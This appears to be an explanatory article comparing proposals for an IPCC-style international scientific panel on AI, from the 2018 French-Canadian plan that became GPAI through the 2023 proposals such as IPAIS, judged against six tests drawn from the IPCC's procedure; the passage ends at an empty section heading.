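# Proposals for an IPCC-style scientific panel on AI before the United Nations created one

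## What makes a scientific panel "IPCC-style"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations (UN) body that assesses climate science for governments. In March 2018, French president Emmanuel Macron called for a similar panel on artificial intelligence (AI), and at least one researcher, Nicolas Miailhe, made the same call at about that time or earlier. The better-known proposals came in 2023, and the UN General Assembly created an AI panel in August 2025.

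"An IPCC for AI" is a loose phrase, so who deserves credit for the idea depends on how one defines it. Commentators often treat proposals for a regulator and proposals for a panel of scientists as the same idea. The IPCC's own procedure is the obvious standard for distinguishing them.

### How the IPCC works

Pouget (2024), in *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, traces the IPCC to meetings in Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985, where an international group of scientists discussed signs that the climate was warming, partly because of human activity. The UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization founded the IPCC in 1988, and the UN General Assembly endorsed its creation that year.

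The IPCC's members are 195 governments. Their representatives meet at least once a year and, according to the IPCC, decide by consensus on the budget, the scope and outline of reports, and the rules of procedure. They also elect the chair and the Bureau, a committee that guides the scientific work. The scientists who write the reports are volunteers. The IPCC said in May 2026 that it "does not conduct its own research, run models or make measurements". It assesses what others publish, currently about 50,000 papers and studies a year.

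The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* describes the route from outline to finished report, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Experts meet to draft an outline. The governments decide whether to go ahead, and agree on the scope, the schedule and the budget.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The Bureau picks from the lists for expertise, while also balancing regions, men and women, and newcomers and veterans. It may add people whom nobody nominated.
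3. The authors write a first draft from the existing literature. They give priority to peer-reviewed papers but may use reports from governments and industry, provided they check the quality.
4. Outside experts comment on the draft, and the authors must consider every comment. Each chapter has at least two review editors who see to it that they do.
5. A second draft goes to experts and governments at the same time, together with a first version of the Summary for Policymakers, the short digest that most officials will read.
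6. After a last round of government comments, delegates meet in plenary and approve the summary line by line, with authors present.

Line-by-line approval covers only the summary. Governments give the full report a weaker endorsement called "acceptance", which means they agree that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without debating its sentences (IPCC, 2024). If delegates cannot reach consensus, the IPCC's governing principles provide for explaining the differing views and, on request, recording them (IPCC, 1998).

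Government delegates edit the summary, but *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes the scientists as having a veto over any change that misstates the science. The IPCC's factsheet describes their role more mildly, saying that authors take part so that changes stay consistent with the underlying report. After the long report is accepted, authors may still change it to make it consistent with the approved summary, but they must identify those changes in writing.

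This process is slow, and a group of scientists could summarise the literature without it, but the plenary serves a political purpose. In *Governmental Approval*, De Pryck explains that approval makes member states active participants in the assessment and gives them ownership of the summary's content. It is also hard for governments to dispute text they have already accepted. In *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*, Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025) add that governments do not usually question the agreed view later, when they negotiate under the UN climate convention.

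Seeking consensus may bias a panel towards moderate findings. Bommasani reports a criticism from climate scholars that IPCC authors tend to concentrate on expected, quantified outcomes, because these are easiest to agree on, and so may play down extreme possibilities. The objection is especially strong for AI because, as Bommasani notes, experts disagree most about the extreme risks.

### The size of the last assessment

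The IPCC divides its work among three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation (cutting emissions or removing greenhouse gases from the air). The IPCC lists 234 authors from 64 countries for Working Group I, the physical science group, alone, and an IPCC infographic gives 14,000 publications for that group's report. Writers often cite these author and publication counts to convey the scale of the IPCC as a whole. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), for example, gives them for "the recent IPCC assessment".

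The second group had 270 authors from 67 countries, by the IPCC's count. The Met Office's *The IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6)* gives 278 authors for the third. The same page puts the works cited at more than 14,000, 34,000 and 18,000 for the three reports respectively. That makes some 66,000 citations, probably with some double counting. For the sixth assessment as a whole, the IPCC (2024) counts 743 authors and review editors, whom it selected from about 2,827 nominations. The totals for the three groups add up to 782, and the gap is most likely due to people joining and resigning during the cycle. By either count, the whole assessment had more than three times as many authors as in the figures usually quoted, and drew on more than four times as many sources.

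Reviewing takes almost as much work as writing. Experts and governments (1,891 and 47 of them, respectively) sent about 78,000 comments on Working Group I's report alone, over three rounds.

The IPCC works in cycles, publishing a full assessment every five to seven years. It finished the sixth in March 2023, began the seventh that July, and plans to release the closing synthesis by late 2029. Governments control the schedule, so they can stall it. At Addis Ababa in October 2026 they failed, for the sixth meeting running, to agree when to publish the next three working group reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Some governments want all three in time for late 2028, when countries complete a formal review of progress under the Paris Agreement. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal supporters of publishing the reports on impacts and mitigation after that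 review. On 4 December the governments agreed a budget for 2027, so work can continue, but they put off the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The United States announced in January 2026 that it was withdrawing from the IPCC.

### Six tests

From this procedure one can draw six tests for any proposed panel on AI.

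| Test | How the IPCC meets it | What would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments convene it | States are the members and set its programme | A group that scientists or companies set up by themselves |
| It assesses existing evidence | Authors weigh published work and do no research of their own | A laboratory, or an agency that gathers data through inspections |
| It is policy-relevant, not policy-prescriptive | Reports set out options and their likely effects | A commission that tells ministers what to do |
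| It picks members for expertise | The Bureau selects authors on their record in the field | A committee of diplomats or lobbyists |
| Governments approve the text | Delegates agree the summary line by line | Experts who publish on their own authority |
| Its reports recur | A new assessment comes every five to seven years | A single inquiry that disbands afterwards |

The policy test needs the most care because the IPCC has not always described its job in the same way. Its first assignment was to prepare "a comprehensive review and recommendations", according to the terms of reference for the 2010 *Independent Review of the IPCC Assessment Process*. The rest of the mandate, which Bommasani quotes, included response strategies and elements for a possible future climate convention. Under the 1998 principles, however, reports "should be neutral with respect to policy". The IPCC (2010) used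 the familiar formula, "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", in a statement on its principles and procedures. An IPCC factsheet explains that this means reports may discuss the implications of different responses, but "they do not tell policymakers what actions to take".

In practice, the IPCC can describe what a measure does but cannot tell anyone to adopt it. Its 2019 report on land found that a mix of policies can deliver better results than a single one. That finding is useful to a minister but leaves the choice open. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, also led a Scottish government commission on the shift to a low-carbon economy. In a speech published by the IPCC (2026), Skea said that the commission, unlike the IPCC, was "unashamedly policy prescriptive", and that it had been "liberating". An AI panel that kept to the same rule as the IPCC could report how often safety tests miss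 a dangerous capability and what licensing has achieved in other industries, but it could not tell a parliament to license AI developers.

The six tests are not equally important. A standing international body that regularly assesses existing evidence for governments, makes no policy and does no research of its own is recognisably an IPCC-style panel, even if delegates do not approve its reports line by line. Line-by-line approval makes the panel a closer copy of the IPCC, but designers have the most reason to drop this feature because it takes the most time and gives governments the most control. Ho and colleagues treat it as optional, suggesting that a panel on AI might adopt it "if legitimacy is the primary concern".

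### Assessing, regulating, researching, convening

Three other kinds of international body turn up in the same debates, each with its own model.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities to check that states keep their commitments. Its counterpart for AI would verify that governments and developers follow common rules, for instance by detecting and inspecting large data centres. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, does research that no single country would easily fund. An AI version would give scientists from many countries shared computing power and access to advanced models for new safety research. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a forum where mostly wealthy countries compare policies. In a similar forum for AI, governments would exchange experience and agree on common principles, as the OECD has already done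 with its AI Principles.

A scientific panel is easy to distinguish from a regulator, which needs powers over those it regulates, and from a laboratory, which produces the evidence that a panel would wait for others to publish. It is harder to distinguish from a forum. Ho and colleagues, who sort the possible institutions by function, count the OECD's work on AI among the early efforts at "building consensus on AI opportunities and risks", which is also the function they assign to an IPCC-like commission. Officials in a forum agree on what they would like to see happen, whereas scientists on a panel first establish what the evidence supports, and officials then endorse the wording.

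A single proposal can also combine several of these functions, and the better-known proposals of 2023 differ in which ones they include. A plan for an agency that studies the risks of AI and then sets binding limits has an IPCC-like part but goes well beyond an IPCC.

### A report that governments commission but do not approve

Whether the International AI Safety Report counts as "IPCC-style" can depend on whether the term requires governments to approve the text sentence by sentence. Governments commissioned the report at the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023, and its first full edition came out in time for the Paris summit of early 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, led a group of 96 experts. Thirty countries, the OECD, the European Union and the UN nominated members of an advisory panel, but no plenary of delegates went through the text line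 by line.

Taken by itself, that first edition passes four of the tests. Governments asked for it, experts wrote it, and they describe their main purpose as synthesising evidence, which satisfies both the evidence test and the policy test. It fails the approval test. As a single commission, it also fails the recurrence test unless further editions follow.

By early 2025, AI had an equivalent of the IPCC if the IPCC's role is to summarise science, but not if its role is to get governments to accept the same facts, since no government had endorsed a single sentence of the report. Bommasani is closer to the second view, arguing that the report is the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy but that forming a scientific consensus is a different task, for which AI had no established process. Bommasani proposes NeurIPS, the field's leading research conference, for that task, but it would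 fail the first test of an IPCC-style panel because governments do not convene it.

Leaving out approval made the process faster. The report took about fifteen months from commission to publication, whereas the IPCC's sixth cycle ran from 2015 to 2023, and no group of countries could delay the release by refusing to agree on a date. This is a serious advantage for a technology that changes within months. But without an approval step, a government that dislikes the findings can ignore them without having to explain why it agreed to them earlier.

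## The French and Canadian panel of 2018 and how it became GPAI

The idea of an IPCC for AI predates the International AI Safety Report by more than five years. Governments first took it up in 2018, when France and Canada set out to build such a panel. In 2020 they launched the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which bears little resemblance to the IPCC.

### Who asked first

Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded the think tank The Future Society in 2014, seems to have called for an IPCC for AI about two months before Macron did. At a Harvard Global Health Institute seminar in January, Miailhe compared AI with climate change and asked for an "Intergovernmental Panel on AI". Scientists around the world would contribute to it, giving policymakers a common set of facts. Gundersen reported the talk in *The Rise of AI and the Need for Global Governance* without giving the year, but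 cited investment figures for 2017 as recent news, so the talk was most likely in January 2018.

Macron presented France's AI strategy at the Collège de France in Paris on 29 March 2018. *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (2018), a press kit from the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research dated that November, lists the creation of "un GIEC de l'IA" among the strategy's priorities. GIEC is the French acronym for the IPCC. The press kit describes the proposed body as a source of independent, worldwide expertise that would inform democratic debate and watch over ethical questions.

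Neither of them was necessarily the first. No call from 2017 or earlier has come to light, but the comparison is easy to make, and somebody may have made it in a talk that left no record. Others were thinking along similar lines. *Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence* (Kohler, Oberholzer and Zahn, 2019), a paper for the Swiss think tank foraus, notes that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called for global governance of AI in 2018 and cited the Paris Agreement as a model. The Paris Agreement is a treaty, though, so his suggestion does not count as a call for a scientific panel.

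In *AI & Global Governance*, an essay that the United Nations University published on 20 December, Miailhe (2018) credited Macron with proposing the panel in March. The essay made a much fuller case for the idea than the Harvard remarks had. Miailhe argued that companies and states were racing to develop AI, and that states that took care over safety and privacy might fall behind in the short term. Every competitor therefore had a reason to lower its standards. A panel could not stop the race, but it could supply facts and benchmarks for governments to negotiate over, as the IPCC had done before the Paris Agreement. Miailhe also wanted the panel to be stricter than the IPCC about "grey literature", meaning work published outside peer-reviewed journals. Much writing on AI is of this kind, some of it sound and some of it scaremongering.

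### What France and Canada announced

On 7 June 2018, shortly before that year's G7 summit in Canada, Macron and the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, announced a joint statement on AI. Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, summarises it in the notice *Signing of the Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* as a call for an "international study group" of experts from government, industry and civil society. The group would add officials and company representatives to the independent experts in Macron's March plan.

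Macron nevertheless kept using the comparison with the IPCC. Speaking at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris on 12 November, he promised to lead the creation of "an equivalent of the renowned IPCC for artificial intelligence" during France's G7 presidency in 2019 (Macron, 2018, *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron*). It was to have a large scope and work with scientists, innovators and civil society. The OECD would support it on innovation, and UNESCO on ethics. Macron insisted that there could be no genuine IPCC for AI without the ethical part.

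The two governments announced a mandate for the International Panel on AI (IPAI) at a G7 conference in Montreal that December. According to the text on the Canadian Prime Minister's website, the panel's mission was to "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI" based on human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation and economic growth. It would write reports at its members' request and set up working groups to share information. It would also follow work on AI at the G7, the G20, the OECD and the UN, identify gaps and help coordinate that work. Its subjects would include scientific advances, economic change, human rights, geopolitics and cultural diversity.

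Both governments presented this as a body modelled on the IPCC. Set against the six tests, the mandate does poorly.

| Test | What the mandate provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Governments convene it | Canada and France set it up and invite others | Passes |
| It assesses existing evidence | It shares research results and draws on others' work, but also does analysis of its own | Passes in part |
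| It is policy-relevant, not policy-prescriptive | Its analysis is meant to guide policy and the adoption of AI | Doubtful |
| It picks members for expertise | Scientists, industry, civil society and governments all contribute expertise, with no rule for choosing individuals | Undecided |
| Governments approve the text | No procedure for approval | Fails |
| Its reports recur | Reports come at members' request, with no fixed cycle | Passes in part |

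The third row matters most because a panel with a mission to support the adoption of AI has already taken a position on one of the main questions governments might ask it, namely whether to adopt AI in a given field at all. In May 2019 the two governments published a declaration for the panel that made it harder to read "responsible adoption" as vague enough to leave room for neutral science. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2019) summarises the declaration, under which participants would commit themselves to ten shared values, including stimulating growth through AI and protecting democratic institutions.

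Governments need not endorse a political programme to join the IPCC, and its members include Russia and Saudi Arabia. It is hard to see how China, one of the two leading countries in AI, could have joined the IPAI on its political terms, or why it would have wanted to.

### Why the panel became a partnership

Canada's innovation minister, Navdeep Bains, and France's digital affairs secretary, Cédric O, published the declaration on 16 May 2019, after a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain, India, New Zealand and the European Union had expressed interest in joining. The United States was the only G7 country missing. Canada and France planned to launch the panel that summer at the G7 summit in Biarritz.

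The launch did not take place. Macron announced at the end of the summit that the work would continue in close collaboration with the OECD under a new name, the Global Partnership on AI, which dropped the word "panel". Two months later, Kohler and colleagues wrote that the change of plan was "possibly" due to American opposition. French officials played down the difference. In September, Bertrand Pailhès, the coordinator of France's AI strategy, told members of parliament that the Biarritz agreement would create "this IPCC of artificial intelligence", according to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès* (2019).

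*The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*, a WIRED article (Simonite, 2020), reported in January 2020 that the United States still disliked the plan. According to Science|Business, a news service on research policy, the US government feared that the group would hold back the development of AI by setting rigid standards or regulations. That fear would be misplaced for an IPCC-style panel, which makes no policy, but it was more reasonable for the IPAI because its founders wanted it to guide policy.

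The Trump administration dropped its opposition in May 2020. Science|Business attributes the change to growing concern in Washington that China's view of the technology would shape the world. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, wrote on Twitter that the pandemic had shown why AI must develop in line with privacy and civil liberties. He added that America had to stand "alongside those who share and promote our values". The list of shared values made the body less like the IPCC, but it fitted the reason the United States gave for joining.

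GPAI opened on 15 June 2020 with the European Union and 14 countries, including India, Mexico and Singapore, as founding members. The OECD ran the secretariat. Four working groups covered responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. A centre in Montreal supported the first two and a centre in Paris the other two. A steering committee, a plenary of experts from the public and private sectors, and a council that included ministers sat above the working groups.

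France and Canada had moved away from the IPCC model before any American objection became public. Industry had been part of the project since June 2018, Macron had asked for the OECD's support that November, and the plan of May 2019 already included the steering committee, the working groups and the expert plenary. American resistance probably explains the new name and the ten-month delay, and perhaps why the OECD's role grew from support to running the secretariat.

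### What GPAI produced

GPAI's members said in their launch statement that they wanted it to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI policy". Its experts were to draw up guidelines, and also to do research and run pilot projects, which are both outside the IPCC's remit. Canada committed up to 15 million Canadian dollars over five years. Yoshua Bengio, who later chaired the International AI Safety Report, was recruited to co-chair the working group on responsible AI. One early task was to study how AI could help with the response to COVID-19.

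The working groups later published reports on particular topics, often with advice. In 2021 GPAI issued recommendations to governments on using AI against climate change. In 2023 some of its experts argued that developers of the most advanced models should have to provide a tool for detecting a model's output before releasing the model. Such advice can be useful to ministers, but it is policy-prescriptive, and separate project reports are not a regular assessment of what researchers know about AI.

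GPAI's membership had grown to 29 by the end of 2022. In July 2024 GPAI and the OECD combined their work on AI in an "integrated partnership". It kept the GPAI name and brought together 44 countries, not including China. OECD members and the other GPAI countries took part on equal terms.

### Can a scientific panel settle ethical questions?

In the week of the Montreal conference, Chivot sharply criticised the project in *French Proposal for an "IPCC of AI"*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of data and AI. Chivot accepted that the IPCC model may suit climate science, "where there is an objective truth". But many disputes about AI, Chivot argued, concern what sort of society people want, or how much economic disruption a country will accept in return for technological progress, and a literature review cannot answer these questions. Chivot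 added that the plan duplicated existing initiatives, such as the European Commission's expert group on AI ethics, and that the G7 would do better to fund research and get laboratories to work together.

The main objection is correct but limited. It applies especially to the French plan, because Macron had made ethics a condition of the whole enterprise. It is much weaker against a panel that follows the IPCC's rule of not answering ethical questions. Climate policy is also full of these questions, such as how much today's poor should give up for people not yet born. A panel on AI could report how often a diagnostic system errs with patients from different ethnic groups and leave governments to decide what error rate is acceptable.

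A panel can gather evidence even about disagreements over values. Miailhe cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy PwC in which people in Nigeria, Turkey and South Africa were roughly twice as willing as people in Britain, Germany and Belgium to let a robot perform major surgery on them. A panel could not say who was right, but delegates negotiating a common safety standard would want to know about the difference.

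Facts and values are not always easy to separate. According to Miailhe, critics of the IPCC have complained that value judgements enter its statements of certainty and that it pays too little attention to political, ethical and cultural contexts. These problems would probably be worse for an AI panel, because deciding which harms to measure is partly an ethical choice and there is no single quantity like global temperature to organise the work around.

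Kohler and colleagues offer the best practical answer, which is to separate the two kinds of question. Scientists would assess what AI can do, what effects it has and which policies work. A broader dialogue with civil society and the public would consider which long-term future with AI is desirable, and a secretariat would collect the themes and ideas for a report. Kohler and colleagues thus concede Chivot's point about ethics but still leave the scientists plenty to do. Their proposal also weakens the charge of duplication because, as they noted in 2019, no institution was continually tracking even how much computing capacity the world had and where it was.

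### A Swiss plan for a closer copy

The Swiss foraus paper came out in October 2019, when GPAI had a name but no settled design. It was meant to steer GPAI back towards the IPCC model, and its plan is much closer to that model than anything France and Canada published. The panel would belong to the UN and be open to every country. Governments would nominate scientists, as they do for the IPCC. Companies and civil society groups could observe and submit material but would have no vote on the final reports. The panel would do no original research, which the paper argued would be too slow and too political for a body with so many members. The paper suggested that the UN look into a separate, leaner organisation for that research, which could also serve as a helpdesk for governments with little expertise of their own.

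There would be three working groups, as at the IPCC. One would monitor and forecast what AI systems can do, another would study effects on society, and the last would review how well policies had worked. Kohler and colleagues departed from the model in two places:

- **Speed.** They wanted assessment cycles of less than five years, special reports on unexpected developments, and a group to look for early warning signs of transformative AI.
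- **Voting.** Each country would have one vote, and decisions would need a qualified majority instead of consensus.

They gave two reasons for changing the voting rule. Under consensus, a few fairly unimportant countries can block findings that do not suit them. Like other critics, they also worried that consensus leads the IPCC to play down extreme risks. They rejected a simple majority because it might damage the reports' authority and put off the great powers. The IPCC's present deadlock over its timetable supports the first reason. But under majority voting, a large enough bloc of governments could push through wording that the evidence does not support, so the scientists would need a firm veto. A government that had lost the vote could also disown the report more easily than one that had agreed to it.

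The authors saw two ways to get such a panel. Switzerland could help develop GPAI into one, or it could start a new one with the UN Office at Geneva. Either way, they wanted the panel in Geneva because the city already hosts the IPCC's secretariat and 179 countries have permanent missions there, so even small states could follow its work. They urged the Swiss government to offer to host GPAI's secretariat in the city. When GPAI was founded eight months later, Switzerland was not among its members, and the secretariat went to the OECD in Paris.

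## The proposals of 2023: a body to assess AI or a body to regulate it

In the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, scientists, company leaders and politicians proposed several new international bodies for AI. Some wanted a panel to assess evidence, and others wanted an agency with a say in the rules. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank on international affairs, later blurred this distinction by listing the IPCC among the models for institutions "to regulate this technology".

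### A panel for the G20 and an agency for the world

In March 2023, the year India chaired the G20, the Hindustan Times published *G20 must set up an international panel on technological change*, by the British astronomer Martin Rees, the physicist Shivaji Sondhi and the biologist Krishnaswamy VijayRaghavan. In *Dealing with the tsunami of AI and other new tech* (Hindustan Times, 2026), they recalled that they had wanted the panel to help humanity through a turbulent period as advances in AI and biology left the laboratory. Their reasoning, which Telecomlive also printed, was that the major powers needed "a shared understanding of what was happening" before they could do anything effective.

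This is an argument for assessment, though of a wider subject than AI. The G20 also had an advantage over GPAI as a sponsor because China, Russia and the United States all belong to it, but it did not take up the idea. By 2026 the authors were asking each government to appoint a senior adviser to analyse and forecast transformative technologies.

Marcus and Reuel (2023) made a very different proposal in The Economist on 18 April. *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence* called for a "global, neutral, non-profit" agency that would look for "governance and technical solutions" to make AI safe. Gary Marcus is an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of current AI systems, and Anka Reuel was then a doctoral student at Stanford.

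Some of the agency's work would resemble assessment, such as finding out how much misinformation is in circulation, how fast the volume is growing and how much AI contributes to it. But the agency would also build the tools to measure these things, which is research, and consider how to penalise people who spread misinformation on a large scale. Marcus and Reuel also wanted it to develop ways of auditing AI systems and to work out what to do about uses that nobody planned for, such as asking a chatbot to judge a job application.

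They gave two precedents and did not choose between them. One was the IAEA, which has inspection rights. The other was the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), whose members make their own laws but take advice from a global agency. They did not mention the IPCC.

Critics saw the proposed agency as a regulator. The Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* warned of a government that could monitor how people use AI and punish them for unapproved uses. Marcus and Reuel had not asked for such powers, but it was clear enough that their proposal leaned toward regulation. Marcus later wrote, in *A CERN for AI and the global governance*, that a new proposal from Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others in many ways mirrored the April article. The new proposal included licensing, auditing and safety reviews before release.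 Marcus reported in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together* that he was recruiting collaborators and asking philanthropists for help in the weeks after the article came out. Even the mildest version of the agency would have been an adviser with its own laboratory, so the article does not belong among the calls for an IPCC for AI.

### The Commission on Frontier AI

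In July, Ho and colleagues set out the differences between these institutions and described four institutional models. The eleven authors included three from Google DeepMind, one from OpenAI, and Bengio.

| Institution | What it would do | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI | The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES | Little research to assess; politicisation |
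| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance | ICAO, the IAEA | Getting states to take part; keeping up with the technology |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Spreading dangerous capabilities; poor infrastructure and education |
| AI Safety Project | Do safety research on a large scale | CERN | Access to companies' models; drawing researchers away from the companies |

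They listed Marcus and Reuel's article and one by OpenAI's leaders among proposals for the governance organisation. They credited Miailhe's 2018 article and the piece by Rees, Sondhi and VijayRaghavan for the Commission.

The Commission would bring experts together to assess topics such as AI's use in sustainable development, the effect of regulation on innovation, the distribution of benefits, and capabilities with both civilian and harmful uses. Ho and colleagues thought governments might have to act on some risks before any harm appeared. They doubted that governments would do so together while experts disagreed even on whether AI could cause human extinction and there was no widely accepted account of where the technology was heading.

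There was little research on the risks of advanced AI for a panel to assess. Ho and colleagues suggested that the Commission encourage more research by holding conferences and publishing research agendas. It could also start by writing a common conceptual framework, as IPBES had done, so that people could fit scattered work together. These steps are compatible with the IPCC model, but Ho and colleagues also suggested that the Commission might combine with the AI Safety Project, which would depart from that model because the merged body would do its own research.

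Ho and colleagues also worried that political interests would influence the Commission. If it followed the IPCC's model, member states would nominate its experts, but AI has no scientific discipline as robust as climate science to withstand political pressure. They wanted a clear buffer between experts and policymakers, with scientists predominating in the working groups and many regions represented in the main decision-making bodies. They conceded that wide representation makes a panel more legitimate but may also make meaningful agreement harder to reach on such uncertain and controversial questions.

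The paper described the Commission's objective as worthwhile "in most circumstances", but said that a Commission, especially one with broad political representation, might not manage to build a consensus. It suggested that less formal advisory panels, with less political authority, might suit the pace of AI better. This is a large concession, because political authority is the main benefit of the IPCC's slow procedure.

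### Two calls before October

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and then ran Inflection AI, is best known in this debate for an article of October 2023, but he had already proposed an IPCC-like body in August with Ian Bremmer, the head of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group. Their Foreign Affairs essay, *The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023), called for at least three separate regimes. The first, a scientific body like the IPCC, would regularly evaluate the state of AI, assess its risks, forecast scenarios and consider "technical policy solutions". The second would borrow from arms control, with a third party policing limits agreed between the United States and China. The third, a "Geotechnology Stability Board", would respond to emergencies and be modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system. If someone uploaded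 an extremely dangerous model, the board would be able to take it down or direct national authorities to do so.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, twice proposed a body for AI similar to the IPCC in September 2023. In New Delhi on the 10th, in the *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20* (2023), she said that the world would need "a similar body to the IPCC", with additional outreach to scientists, entrepreneurs and innovators. Three days later, in the *2023 State of the Union Address*, she told the European Parliament that the body should cover both risks and benefits, with "scientists, tech companies and independent experts all around the table". She discussed regulation under a separate heading, along with the EU's AI Act. She did not say who would appoint the body's members or approve its reports.

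### The International Panel on AI Safety

On 19 October, two weeks before Britain's AI Safety Summit, the Financial Times published *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), by Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They proposed an International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS) that would regularly report which models exist, what they can do, who is deploying them and how they might develop over the next three years. Computer scientists and researchers would staff and lead the panel, "rather than political appointees or diplomats". Suleyman and Schmidt did not credit any earlier proposal, including the one in Foreign Affairs.

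*Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) was a longer design that set out seven principles. The Carnegie Endowment, whose president was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, published it on 27 October, a day after Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, proposed an expert panel of his own. The seven signatories included Schmidt, Bremmer and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

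The panel would have no regulatory or policymaking authority. It would deal only with safety and security, a narrower scope than von der Leyen's, and leave research to a network of safety institutes. The signatories went beyond the IPCC model in wanting the panel to help produce metrics where none existed and to advance new international benchmarks. They wrote that its work would "initially" be purely fact-finding, which leaves room for its role to change. They left funding, governance and international support for further discussion.

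Some readers still took IPAIS for a regulator. Lewis wrote in *AI hysteria is out of control*, an article for the online magazine Spiked, that Suleyman and Schmidt wanted a panel "to regulate the technology". In the same weeks Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that oversight of the industry could start with a body similar to the IPCC, according to OODA Loop's *AI risk must be treated as seriously as climate crisis*. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* reported that he wanted a body "for the regulation of artificial intelligence". This description was more accurate than Lewis's, since Hassabis did see the panel as a first step towards oversight.

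### Does the case for IPAIS hold up?

Suleyman and Schmidt's argument depends on four claims:

1. Lawmakers lack reliable knowledge of what AI can do and how fast it is developing.
2. An independent body of experts can supply that knowledge.
3. The body will stay impartial if it does no primary research and proposes no policies.
4. The leading companies will report to it.

Hardly anyone disputed that lawmakers knew too little about AI. Even Lewis agreed, but he blamed the experts for the confusion. His main example was Ian Hogarth, the chair of the British government's AI taskforce, who had warned that "God-like AI" could make the human race obsolete or destroy it. Lewis thought a panel would give weight to the most alarmist voices and close down the debate. But a minister who hears both men needs a way to find out which of them the evidence supports. Their disagreement is therefore also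 a reason to have a panel, though it shows how much would depend on who chose the experts.

Whether experts could supply the knowledge in 2023 is more doubtful, because Ho and colleagues had found little research on the risks. Suleyman and Schmidt also wanted predictions, for which evidence is especially scarce. Their praise for the IPCC partly answers this doubt, because they valued it for establishing what the world does not know as well as what it does. By early 2025, there was also enough material for the International AI Safety Report to provide a full assessment. That answers the worry about material, but not Ho and colleagues' doubt about consensus.

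The thin literature also weakens the claim about impartiality. A panel that does no research has little to report if others have published little. To address this, the seven signatories proposed letting IPAIS develop metrics and benchmarks. But whoever designs a benchmark influences which models look dangerous, so the proposal brings back some of the conflict of interest that Suleyman and Schmidt hoped to avoid by keeping the panel out of research.

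In October 2023, three of the people proposing IPAIS had interests in AI companies: Suleyman and Amodei each ran one, and Schmidt had invested in Suleyman's. Lewis suspected the big companies of stoking fear to get licensing rules that would protect their lead. One could equally suspect them of trying to delay regulation, since Suleyman and Schmidt wanted lawmakers to learn about AI before they "charge head first into over-regulating". Neither suspicion fits the record very well, because IPAIS could not have licensed anyone, and two months earlier Bremmer and Suleyman had written that voluntary pledges, including Inflection's, were no substitute for binding regulation.

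The published summary of the design includes little protection against company influence. The signatories promised analysis free of commercial bias but set no rule on conflicts of interest. They wrote only, under the heading "Impartial", that the panel should respect and protect corporate intellectual property so that all the major players would feel comfortable sharing information. The Swiss plan of 2019 was stricter, giving companies no vote on the reports.

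The claim that companies will report to the panel is the weakest of the four. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without a company's permission, but much of the evidence about the newest AI models belongs to the firms that build them. The Carnegie Endowment (August 2024) pointed out that favouring peer-reviewed research for the sake of rigour rules out the most current information that companies hold. Suleyman and Schmidt expected a trusted body to create norms of openness even before any law required companies to be open. Where companies refused full access, the panel would compile whatever was public.

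Companies might tell an AI panel without regulatory powers things they would not tell a regulator. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) cited a precedent, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. The same participants warned that AI developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to understate the risks of their systems. IPAIS would have had no means of checking what it received. A proposal for a Global AI Observatory, published by MIT Sloan, relied less on companies' descriptions of their own models. It called for a standard worldwide database of incidents in which AI systems had affected the real world.

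### Would it be a "historic mistake"?

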